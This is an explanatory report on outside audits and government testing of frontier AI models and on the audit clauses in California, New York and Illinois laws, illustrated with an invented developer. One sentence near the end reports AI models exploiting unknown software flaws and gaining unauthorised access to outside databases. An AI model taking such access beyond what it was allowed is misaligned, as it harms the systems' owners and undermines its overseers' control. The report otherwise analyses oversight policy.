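# Independent Auditors and Government Testing of Frontier AI

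## What lies between a regulator's review and a company's own word?

Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models, which are highly capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing one, the developer's staff judge whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards would prevent that. Outsiders then have to decide how far to trust that judgement. At one extreme, a government agency can examine the evidence and hold back the release if it is not satisfied. At the other, everyone can take the company's word. Outside checking is a middle option, in which someone who neither works for the developer nor has authority over it examines its records or tests its model and reports the result.

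Proposals for outside audits of AI developers are becoming obligations. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The US state laws use numerical thresholds to determine which companies they cover. Under *California SB 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and only large developers have the heavier duties. New York's law uses nearly identical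 definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California and Illinois also define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

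Computing power is only a stand-in for capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who propose an auditing system in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to define a frontier system as any general-purpose system within a year of the state of the art, because capability bears more directly on risk. That definition is harder to write into a statute, since a company needs to know before it starts training whether the law will apply. California has told its Department of Technology to consider this need when it reviews the definitions each year.

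### What a risk assessment contains

Developers typically assess risk in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers. Staff first assess capabilities by testing what the model could do for someone who meant harm and comparing the results with thresholds the company set beforehand. They then assess mitigations, such as filters on the model's answers and protection against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They conclude either that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that it has the ability and the safeguards keep the remaining risk low enough.

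The developer writes its own safety framework, which sets the thresholds and the rules for what happens when a model crosses one. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced a Risk Report of more than 100 pages in February 2026, weighing several kinds of catastrophic risk against its safeguards. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has separate parts on what such reports should contain, what the company may redact and how outsiders review them.

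A reader of such a document cannot easily tell whether it is right, partly because some of it is missing. California lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe the redaction and give a reason where they safely can. For example, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the section of Anthropic's report on the risk that a model might automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers had and the public did not: five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

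Full publication would not be enough for readers to check a company's claims. A test score means little unless the reader knows the exact conditions of the test. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes these conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Readers also can't always repeat the test, because a company may keep its most dangerous model in-house or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards, and an ordinary account gives access to neither. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) also warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most.

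### Self-certification and regulator review

Under self-certification, the developer declares that it has assessed its risks and met its obligations. California's law comes close to this, because a large developer writes its own framework and judges its own compliance. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about the risks or the compliance, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. No outsider has to examine the developer's claims before release, but the state does receive reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

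Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design and disclose their own risk practices, and government bodies verify their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report also states, "Transparency alone is insufficient," and calls for independent verification, citing the tobacco industry as a cautionary example. The advocacy group ARI uses that passage to criticize the law in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may end up enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases.

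Self-assessment has merits. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, notes that people with direct access to a system can examine it thoroughly, and that their paperwork gives later investigators something to work from. But the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also has an incentive to release it, because it is competing on capability, speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Even without bad faith, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts.

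In a regulator's review, a public authority examines the developer's evidence and can require changes or block a release. No private assessor has these powers. The United States, for example, began requiring approval of medicines before sale after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. But an agency needs staff who can argue with the company's engineers on equal terms, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough of them, or adapt as fast as the models change. They would also rather not concentrate all oversight of AI in one institution.

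### Audits and model evaluations

Outside checking takes two forms, which people often confuse. Bogen complains that the field uses "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, so the parties to a scheme expect different things from it.

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's practices and records against stated criteria and issues a signed report. The auditor reads the framework, the test logs and the record of the release decision, interviews staff, and checks whether the company did what it said it would. Such an audit usually assesses compliance with the developer's own rules and may not assess whether those rules are adequate.

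A model evaluation tests the model itself to measure what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers set the model tasks, or try to trick it into answering questions it should refuse. When outsiders do this before public release, it is usually called pre-deployment testing. Private groups carry it out, and so do the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' main AI testing bodies. A government tester is not necessarily a regulator, so it may find a serious flaw and have no authority to delay the release.

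Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, makes the same distinction more generally in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. Some assessors generate facts, for example by testing a model for dangerous capabilities or trying to break into a company's computers. Others analyse evidence that someone else produced, as METR does when it reviews a developer's risk report. Buck thinks the skills may be so different that one organisation need not have both, and finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* so often treat the two kinds of work as one activity.

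Brundage and colleagues' ideal audit combines verification and evaluation, with deep access to confidential material. They use "verify" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluate" to mean measuring the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. The two are combined because each misleads on its own. An auditor who only tests the model can find that a filter fails but will not learn that a manager overruled the safety team, while one who only reads the company's records may learn about the manager but miss the failing filter. This is compatible with Buck's point about who should do the work, since a complete check needs both kinds of evidence, though perhaps from different organisations.

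### Six questions for any scheme

A reader learns little from a scheme's name. These questions get further:

1. Who chooses the assessor?
2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the criteria?
4. What may the assessor see?
5. Who receives the findings?
6. Who can act on them?

Bogen judges an assessment's independence by whether the developer controls which systems are examined, what the assessor may ask and how much of the answer becomes public. A developer can also share control. Since a policy change in April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's governance structure, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and has the power to approve the company's choice of reviewer. Illinois lets a developer pay its auditor but forbids fees that depend on the result.

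An assessor who has seen confidential evidence may publish only a verdict, and the reader must then trust the assessor instead of the company. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" but insists the term is not an insult. The practice protects trade secrets, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the reasoning. METR tries to reduce the problem by marking where private evidence shaped its conclusions.

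Some less familiar proposals combine public criteria with private oversight. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a group of proposals that rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, which compete to certify developers against those outcomes. In a version by the scholar Gillian Hadfield, developers must buy this oversight.

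### One developer under each arrangement

Larkfield, an invented company, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had $2 billion in revenue last year, so it passes both thresholds. In its risk assessment, the company concludes that the model will not give a novice useful help in making a dangerous pathogen, because a filter blocks such requests. The assessment contains a mistake that nobody at Larkfield has noticed. The safety team tested the filter on an earlier version of the model, and engineers have since retrained the model.

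The table gives a plausible form of each arrangement, with outside checking split into its two kinds. Real schemes vary.

| | Self-certification | Third-party audit | Government model evaluation | Regulator review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Larkfield, from its own staff | Larkfield, from outside firms | The testing institute, if Larkfield agrees to a test | The legislature, which names an agency |
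| Who pays? | Larkfield | Larkfield | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, or Larkfield through fees |
| Who sets the criteria? | Larkfield | Larkfield's framework, plus any statute | The institute | The agency or the legislature |
| What may the assessor see? | Everything | Records and staff, as contract or law provides | The model, as far as Larkfield allows | Whatever the agency can lawfully demand |
| Who receives the findings? | Larkfield; the public gets a summary | Larkfield; the state and public get a redacted copy | Larkfield; the public may get a summary | The agency |
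| Who can act on them? | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield | The agency, which can block the release |

If Larkfield certifies itself, it publishes its conclusion and releases the model. The claim about the filter is unsupported, but the staff believed it, and under a rule like California's they may not have broken any law.

An auditor who compares the test log with the release record will find the mismatch and report it. Larkfield then decides whether to repeat the test. An auditor whose contract covers only the finished assessment will miss it, because the mistake is in the log.

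Government testers who receive the release version can attack the filter directly. If they get past it, they tell Larkfield about the flaw, but they may never learn why the company's own tests missed it. Testers given a few days instead of a few weeks might also have missed it.

The regulator can demand the log, order a new test and hold the model until the results arrive, but an official still has to think to ask which version the safety team tested.

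### The case for outside checking, and the worry

Outside assessment has several advantages over relying on Larkfield's word alone. An outside assessor has less to gain from the release and doesn't share the team's habits. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, accepts that outside assessors can add independence and expertise in appropriate contexts. An assessor who works with several companies can also compare them and help one adopt a good safeguard from another.

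Brundage and colleagues argue against waiting for a regulator because they expect private auditors to hire specialists and change their methods faster than a public agency could. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the market they recommend. Their argument is also stronger against a new agency starting from nothing than against government testing in general, since they praise the work of AISI and CAISI. They want governments to set minimum standards for private auditors, accredit or supervise them, and penalise negligent ones, much as governments do with financial auditors.

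Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is as much a problem for private auditors as for government testers.

The basic worry is about the assessor's position more than its skill. Suppose Larkfield picks the auditor, pays it, supplies the criteria and alone decides what to do with the report. The auditor then has no power over the release and has a reason to keep its client happy. The AI Frontiers essay makes this objection and proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer stands to lose its own money if it misjudges the risk. Independence and power are each useful without the other. An independent assessor who cannot stop a release can still publish an embarrassing report, and an assessor who is not independent but can withhold a certificate can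 still force a company to answer questions. An assessor with neither lends the company credibility without scrutinizing it. The public could then be worse off than under self-certification, where nobody assumes that an outsider has checked.

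## What would SB 1047 have required of auditors, and why did SB 53 drop them?

California's legislature first voted for compulsory audits of AI developers in August 2024, when it passed Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which included an audit clause from July 2025, but legislators removed the clause by September and passed the bill without it. New York legislators dropped a similar clause from their own bill the same year.

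### What the auditor had to do

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to install safeguards and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

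From 1 January 2026, section 22603(e) would have required each developer to hire a third-party auditor every year to check compliance with all of these duties. A company could follow a weak protocol exactly and still fail to take reasonable care, and the auditor would have had to report that failure. The audit would therefore have covered whether a company followed its own rules and, to some extent, whether its safeguards were good enough. The adequacy of the safeguards would have been hard to judge, because nobody had yet established what reasonable care meant for a frontier model. The bill listed some considerations, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models.

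The developer would have had to give the auditor whatever unredacted materials the audit required. To make those materials more useful, the section also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to write their protocols clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. At Larkfield, the invented company whose safety team tested the wrong version of a filter, an auditor with the test records could have found the mistake. It is less clear that the auditor could have demanded the model and attacked the filter directly, since the clause mentions materials but not testing.

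SB 1047 would have required the auditor's report to assess the developer's steps to comply, identify any violations and recommend improvements. The report would also have had to examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. That could have exposed a manager who overruled the safety team. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report.

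The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state attorney general, who could ask for the full version. The developer could redact the report only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The full report was exempt from public-records requests.

SB 1047 would have required an audit every year but not before release, so a model could have been on the market for months before an auditor looked at it. The auditor would have had no power over the release. If the audit report revealed a violation, the attorney general could have sued for an injunction. If the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which was about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. The cap would have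 risen to 30% for later violations.

SB 1047 would have barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, and the attorney general could have sued auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly. Penalties could have reached $100,000 for a repeat violation and $10 million in total for related violations. The penalty clause was loosely drafted. Its $50,000 cap for a first violation refers only to a separate section on operators of computing clusters. It also singles out paragraph 6 of the audit provisions, which concerns publication by the developer, although the ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph 7. The second error might not have mattered much, since an auditor who knowingly misrepresents something has also broken the rules intentionally.

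### Independence left for later

The bill called for an "independent audit" but did not define independence. It set no limit on an auditor's fees, shareholdings or other work for the same client, and it did not stop auditors from taking jobs with companies they had audited. The California Legislature was stricter about the Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member state body the bill would have created. Board members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

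SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue binding requirements for auditors by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. The agency would have had to consider existing auditing standards and consult academics, industry and others. Its rules would also have had to be consistent with guidance from two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The Board of Frontier Models would then have had to approve them.

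Delegating these rules was defensible, because few firms had audited a frontier developer in 2024 and an agency could revise its rules every year as it learned what worked. But legislators were voting for an audit without knowing how independent the auditor would be. That would depend partly on the board, where the governor would appoint five of the nine members, including one from the AI industry.

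Audits would have begun a year before the agency's deadline for issuing auditing rules, so a developer could have hired its first auditor before any binding rule on independence existed. Until then, the auditor would have had only the bill's general instruction to follow "best practices for auditors". The audit clause also cited the wrong subdivision for the agency's rules. It referred to subdivision (d), which deals with computing thresholds, instead of subdivision (e), which contains the auditing rules.

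### The veto message does not mention audits

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because of which models it covered. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could prove equally dangerous. It also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Newsom wanted rules that followed the evidence about AI capabilities and could keep pace with the technology.

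Newsom did not list audits among his reasons for the veto. He summarised the bill as a set of required safeguards and policies plus a new state board, and he did not criticise outside checking. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. This does not show that he supported audits, because a governor who rejects a whole bill need not object to each clause. An article in Lawfare lists mandatory audits among the bill's main features, but the objections it attributes to Newsom concern the bill's breadth and the pace of technological change.

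SB 53 makes the veto an even weaker explanation for the loss of audits. It dropped audits, which Newsom had not mentioned, but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the kind of size test he had criticised, and reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue.

### What the Working Group recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that July, quotes the report's passages on outside assessment at length.

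The Working Group argued that a developer can disclose only what it knows, and that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology. It called third-party risk assessment "essential" and gave three reasons. Thousands of people outside the companies are willing to look for problems, far more than any developer could employ. Their backgrounds are more varied, so they may notice harms that developers overlook. They are also independent, meaning free of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with the developer.

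The last reason fits poorly with the audits in SB 1047. The Working Group distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", whom developers hire to evaluate their models. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays looks more like a contractor. An annual audit by a single firm would also lack the number and variety of evaluators that the group valued. Researchers who probe a model on their own initiative would be more independent, numerous and varied, but they usually lack access to confidential records, which auditors need most.

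The group also thought developers would benefit, because verified compliance might reduce a company's legal liability and public comparisons could lead companies to compete on safety. However, people who commented on a draft in March 2025 warned that third-party evaluation was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models.

Readers disagreed about what the report implied for legislation. The Assembly committee treated it as support for compulsory audits, and MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* describes it as recommending third-party audits. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, and its allies wrote that the report did not endorse any specific bill. They listed four of the report's recommendations that SB 53 would carry out, none of them compulsory audits: published safety protocols, published risk assessment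 results, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

### SB 53 gains an audit clause

SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee thought this was a serious gap and compared it to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that there might not be enough qualified auditors, but argued that government can help create a market that serves the public when ordinary commercial demand will not. Wiener agreed to an amendment that required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow.

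The July clause was weaker than its predecessor in most respects.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 as amended in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2030 |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the duties in the bill, including reasonable care | Compliance with the developer's own protocol, and whether the protocol is clear enough to check |
| What the auditor may see | Unredacted materials, as necessary | Everything produced to comply with the law, and other materials reasonably necessary |
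| What the attorney general receives | A redacted report, and the full one on request | A high-level summary |
| What the public receives | A redacted report on each developer | Anonymised information in a yearly state report |
| Maximum penalty for an auditor | $100,000 for a repeat violation; $10 million in total for related ones | $10,000 |

The clause improved on SB 1047 by specifying the expertise auditors needed. Each audit team needed at least one person who knew corporate compliance and one who knew the technical safety of AI models. The clause also barred auditors from misrepresenting a material fact or knowingly leaving one out.

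The most important change was that the auditor could only compare a company's conduct with its own protocol, because SB 53 required developers to describe their safety practices but set no standard for how good those practices had to be. A developer would pass by following clear but undemanding rules, and would get a critical report if its protocol was vague. The committee hoped audits would also show whether developers were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk, but the clause did not require auditors to assess that.

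The clause again required an "independent" auditor without defining the word. This time, no agency had the job of writing a definition later.

### Why the clause disappeared

The audit requirement was gone from SB 53 by 5 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists its removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers' risk assessments of models they used internally would no longer be public.

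The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. The committee's summary attributes the changes to the opposition in general. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. The evidence therefore suggests that dropping the audits was a political concession, but it does not show which group asked for it.

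Concern about a shortage of auditors is a less convincing explanation. The 2030 start date had already dealt with that concern, and legislators could have postponed it again if the auditing industry grew too slowly. An opponent of the mandate could reply that it was premature to require a service with no agreed standards, and that removing the clause would have no effect for four years because no audit was due before then. But the committee had wanted the fixed date partly to encourage firms to start training auditors, and without the mandate those firms were no longer guaranteed customers.

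### A shorter disclosure about outside testers

SB 53 also dropped a less demanding requirement that would have helped people judge outside assessments. Under the July text, a developer that hired outsiders to assess a model would have had to publish their results. It would also have had to disclose how much access the assessors had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public and government officials.

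SB 53 as enacted requires a large developer to summarise only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Suppose a developer, Larkfield, gives a testing company four days to test its model for biological risks, under a contract that forbids publication. The July version of the bill would have required Larkfield to disclose the time limit and the publication ban. Under the enacted law, it could arguably write only that an outside company helped assess biological risks, and a reader might then give the test more weight than it deserves.

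The shortage of auditors cannot explain this change. The July duty applied only where an outside assessment had already taken place, so the developer knew the terms and only had to write them down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the revision as simplifying the disclosure requirements.

Outside assessors lost some legal protection as well. The July text of SB 53 barred developers from using contracts to stop an outside assessor from giving the attorney general evidence of a catastrophic risk. By September, the whistleblower protections covered only certain employees of the developer and left out contractors, so outside assessors would have less protection than those employees.

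### New York dropped its audits before the bill passed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began with an audit requirement. Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the bill in March 2025, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. The bill's texts show that the audit requirement was gone before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated substantial changes and signed the bill in December.

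New York's RAISE Act lost its requirement for independent compliance audits when legislators amended it. Version A6453-A still had the requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced*. The next version, A6453-B, has no audit clause in the full text that the policy database AGORA reproduces as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). It still required developers to keep test records that third parties could use to repeat the tests, but it did not require them to let anyone do so. MultiState noted the removal in June 2025, the week California's Working Group published its report, when the New York bill was awaiting the governor's decision.

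The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) also names version B, so legislators removed the audit requirement between versions A and B, before they sent the bill to Hochul. City & State New York (2025) describes the governor's later proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders then strengthened, but the bill no longer had an audit requirement when she proposed it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that, after the rewrite, New York's disclosure duty matches California's and covers only the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

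In July 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called third-party audits arguably the most significant difference between New York's RAISE Act and SB 53, and cited the New York bill's passage as a sign of their importance. But the committee's footnote links to version A of the bill, and both houses in New York had by then passed version B, which dropped the audit requirement.

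### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 does not require developers to disclose enough about outside assessments for readers to compare them across companies. Two developers could report similar outside involvement even if one had allowed weeks of unrestricted testing and the other only a few days under a confidentiality agreement. From January 2027, state agencies must report each year on safety incidents, whistleblower complaints and the law's definitions, but the law does not require a report on outside evaluations.

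METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report shows that better disclosure is possible, because it listed the confidential material that the reviewers had seen. SB 53 does not require such a list, so a company can legally reveal less.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.), the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of how to implement SB 53, calls the law "a critical first step" but concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. It notes that the risks have become less hypothetical since the law passed, because AI models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study's contributors know the law well but are not detached from it. Cuéllar, who co-led the Working Group, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident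 reports under SB 53.

When New York finished its law, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* predicted that safety advocates would try to add audits to the state laws. Illinois passed an audit requirement in 2026. In December, a new bill, the Assure Act, proposed one in California, where two earlier attempts had failed. The bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's (2026) *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

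## What do the state audit laws of 2026 require?

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first US law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California added two laws on 9 September. One lets the state recognise expert assessors and the other requires certain AI auditors to register, but neither requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor. Virginia has ordered a study.

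### The annual audit in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's Act. A company that becomes "large" after that date has 90 days to start. Section 10 covers the safety framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. These are most of a developer's duties under the Act, and they largely match those in California. The audit need not cover the rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

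The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who starts work in January 2028 will have almost no record of compliance to examine. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report could appear well after January 2028.

Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing, where such standards cover how to plan the work and gather evidence. These standards are little help in judging whether a test of biological capability was any good. No state body approves auditors in advance, so if a developer chose an unqualified firm, the attorney general could object only afterwards, by arguing that the developer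 had not obtained the audit the law requires.

To keep the auditor independent, the Act bans the developer and the auditor from having any financial interest in each other. Larkfield, the invented developer with the untested filter, could not hire a firm that owned Larkfield shares or one that Larkfield had invested in. Larkfield may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

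These rules are firmer than SB 1047's, which left independence to a state agency, but the Act does not define "financial interest". It also has no explicit rule on consulting work for the same client, on how many years a firm may audit the same developer, or on auditors who later go to work for the developer. A firm that earned most of its income from Larkfield could arguably pass both tests, despite its strong incentive to keep the contract. For other conflicts, the Act relies on disclosure. The report must describe how the firm manages them and state any that affect the people who worked on the audit.

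### What the auditor may see and must report

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose conditions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and forbid the auditor from keeping or removing anything.

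Developers have good reason to fear leaks, since thieves would want an auditor's files. But an auditor who cannot copy a test log may struggle to defend a finding months later if the company disputes it. The Act has no procedure for settling disagreements about which materials are necessary, and its list of punishable violations does not include refusing access. To punish a refusal, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary records is not the audit the law requires. The Act also does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor may have to rely on the company's records of its tests.

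The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- the company's internal controls, in detail, including whether it has appointed senior staff to run them and given them real power;
- who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the method, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

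The lead auditor must sign it, and the part on internal controls closely follows SB 1047's.

The clauses compare with SB 1047's as follows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | All the developer's duties, including reasonable care | The duties in section 10, including following its own framework |
| Competence | "Best practices", with agency rules to come | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing safety experts |
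| Independence | Undefined, with agency rules to come | No financial interest in either direction; no pay that depends on results |
| Access | Unredacted materials, as necessary | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security conditions |
| What the attorney general receives | A redacted report, and the full one on request | A redacted report |
| Maximum penalty for the developer | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
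| Maximum penalty for the auditor | $10 million in total for related violations | None in the Act |

A developer in Illinois can incur the penalty for failing to have an audit, publishing a document that does not meet the Act's requirements, or breaking its own framework, even if no one is harmed. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be 0.05% of Larkfield's annual revenue of $2 billion. The Act's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the attorney general could not use it against a careless or dishonest auditor.

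### A pass for substantial compliance

The Act does not define "substantially" or "material", so the auditor decides which lapses are too small to report. But the penalty clause applies to any developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", however small the lapse. A developer could therefore break the law in a way that its auditor does not have to report. Some discretion is sensible, since a report that listed every late signature would be hard to use, but it requires the auditor to guess in advance which lapses could matter for safety.

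If Larkfield's framework promises to test the release version of a model, the auditor should report the outdated filter test as a deviation, and would probably consider it material because the release decision depended on the filter. If the framework promises only to test safeguards before release, Larkfield has arguably complied, and the auditor could report substantial compliance even though the filter fails.

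The wording of the framework therefore matters more than the word "substantially". Illinois requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, the developer must explain how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before deploying a model. An auditor can confirm that the review took place without agreeing with its conclusion.

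The ban on misleading statements lets Illinois auditors go somewhat further. Because the ban is part of section 10, an auditor arguably has to ask whether the company's public claims about catastrophic risk are true. Larkfield's claim about the filter has no support, and an auditor who noticed this could report it even if Larkfield had fully followed its framework. But the ban, like California's, has a good-faith exception that may cover Larkfield.

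### Who can read the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. Both the attorney general and the agency can request access to the report, but the clause granting access refers to a report "with redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds similar to California's, and must describe each one where it can do so safely.

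The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, but no clause entitles the state to see it. The audit clause already read the same way in the version that the Senate sent to the House, which the Illinois General Assembly also publishes.

Legislators apparently expected the state to obtain full reports sometimes, because the Act exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" that the agency or attorney general holds. A developer could hand one over voluntarily, or the attorney general might get it in a lawsuit or by using powers under other laws, which the Act leaves intact. The attorney general would usually need some grounds for suspicion first, and the evidence may be in the passage that the company removed. Larkfield could fairly argue for redacting the description of its failing filter because it would show attackers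 what to try. Officials would then learn that the auditor had written something sensitive about a safeguard, but perhaps not that nobody had tested it on the released model. They could challenge the redaction as excessive, but they would have to do so without knowing what it covered.

### A federal standard must include audits

Illinois will let developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own Act, but only if the standard requires independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The standard's incident-reporting rules must also be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. The state agency must first designate the federal law, regulation or guidance document as suitable. A developer that chooses this route declares its choice to the agency, and any breach of the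 federal standard then counts as a violation of the Illinois Act.

The condition stops developers from using a federal disclosure rule to avoid the audit. It requires slightly more than Illinois does, because the federal audits must cover incident reporting as well as risk assessment. A company's voluntary promise to hire an auditor would not qualify, since it is not a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Congress could still pass a law that overrides the state's.

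### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

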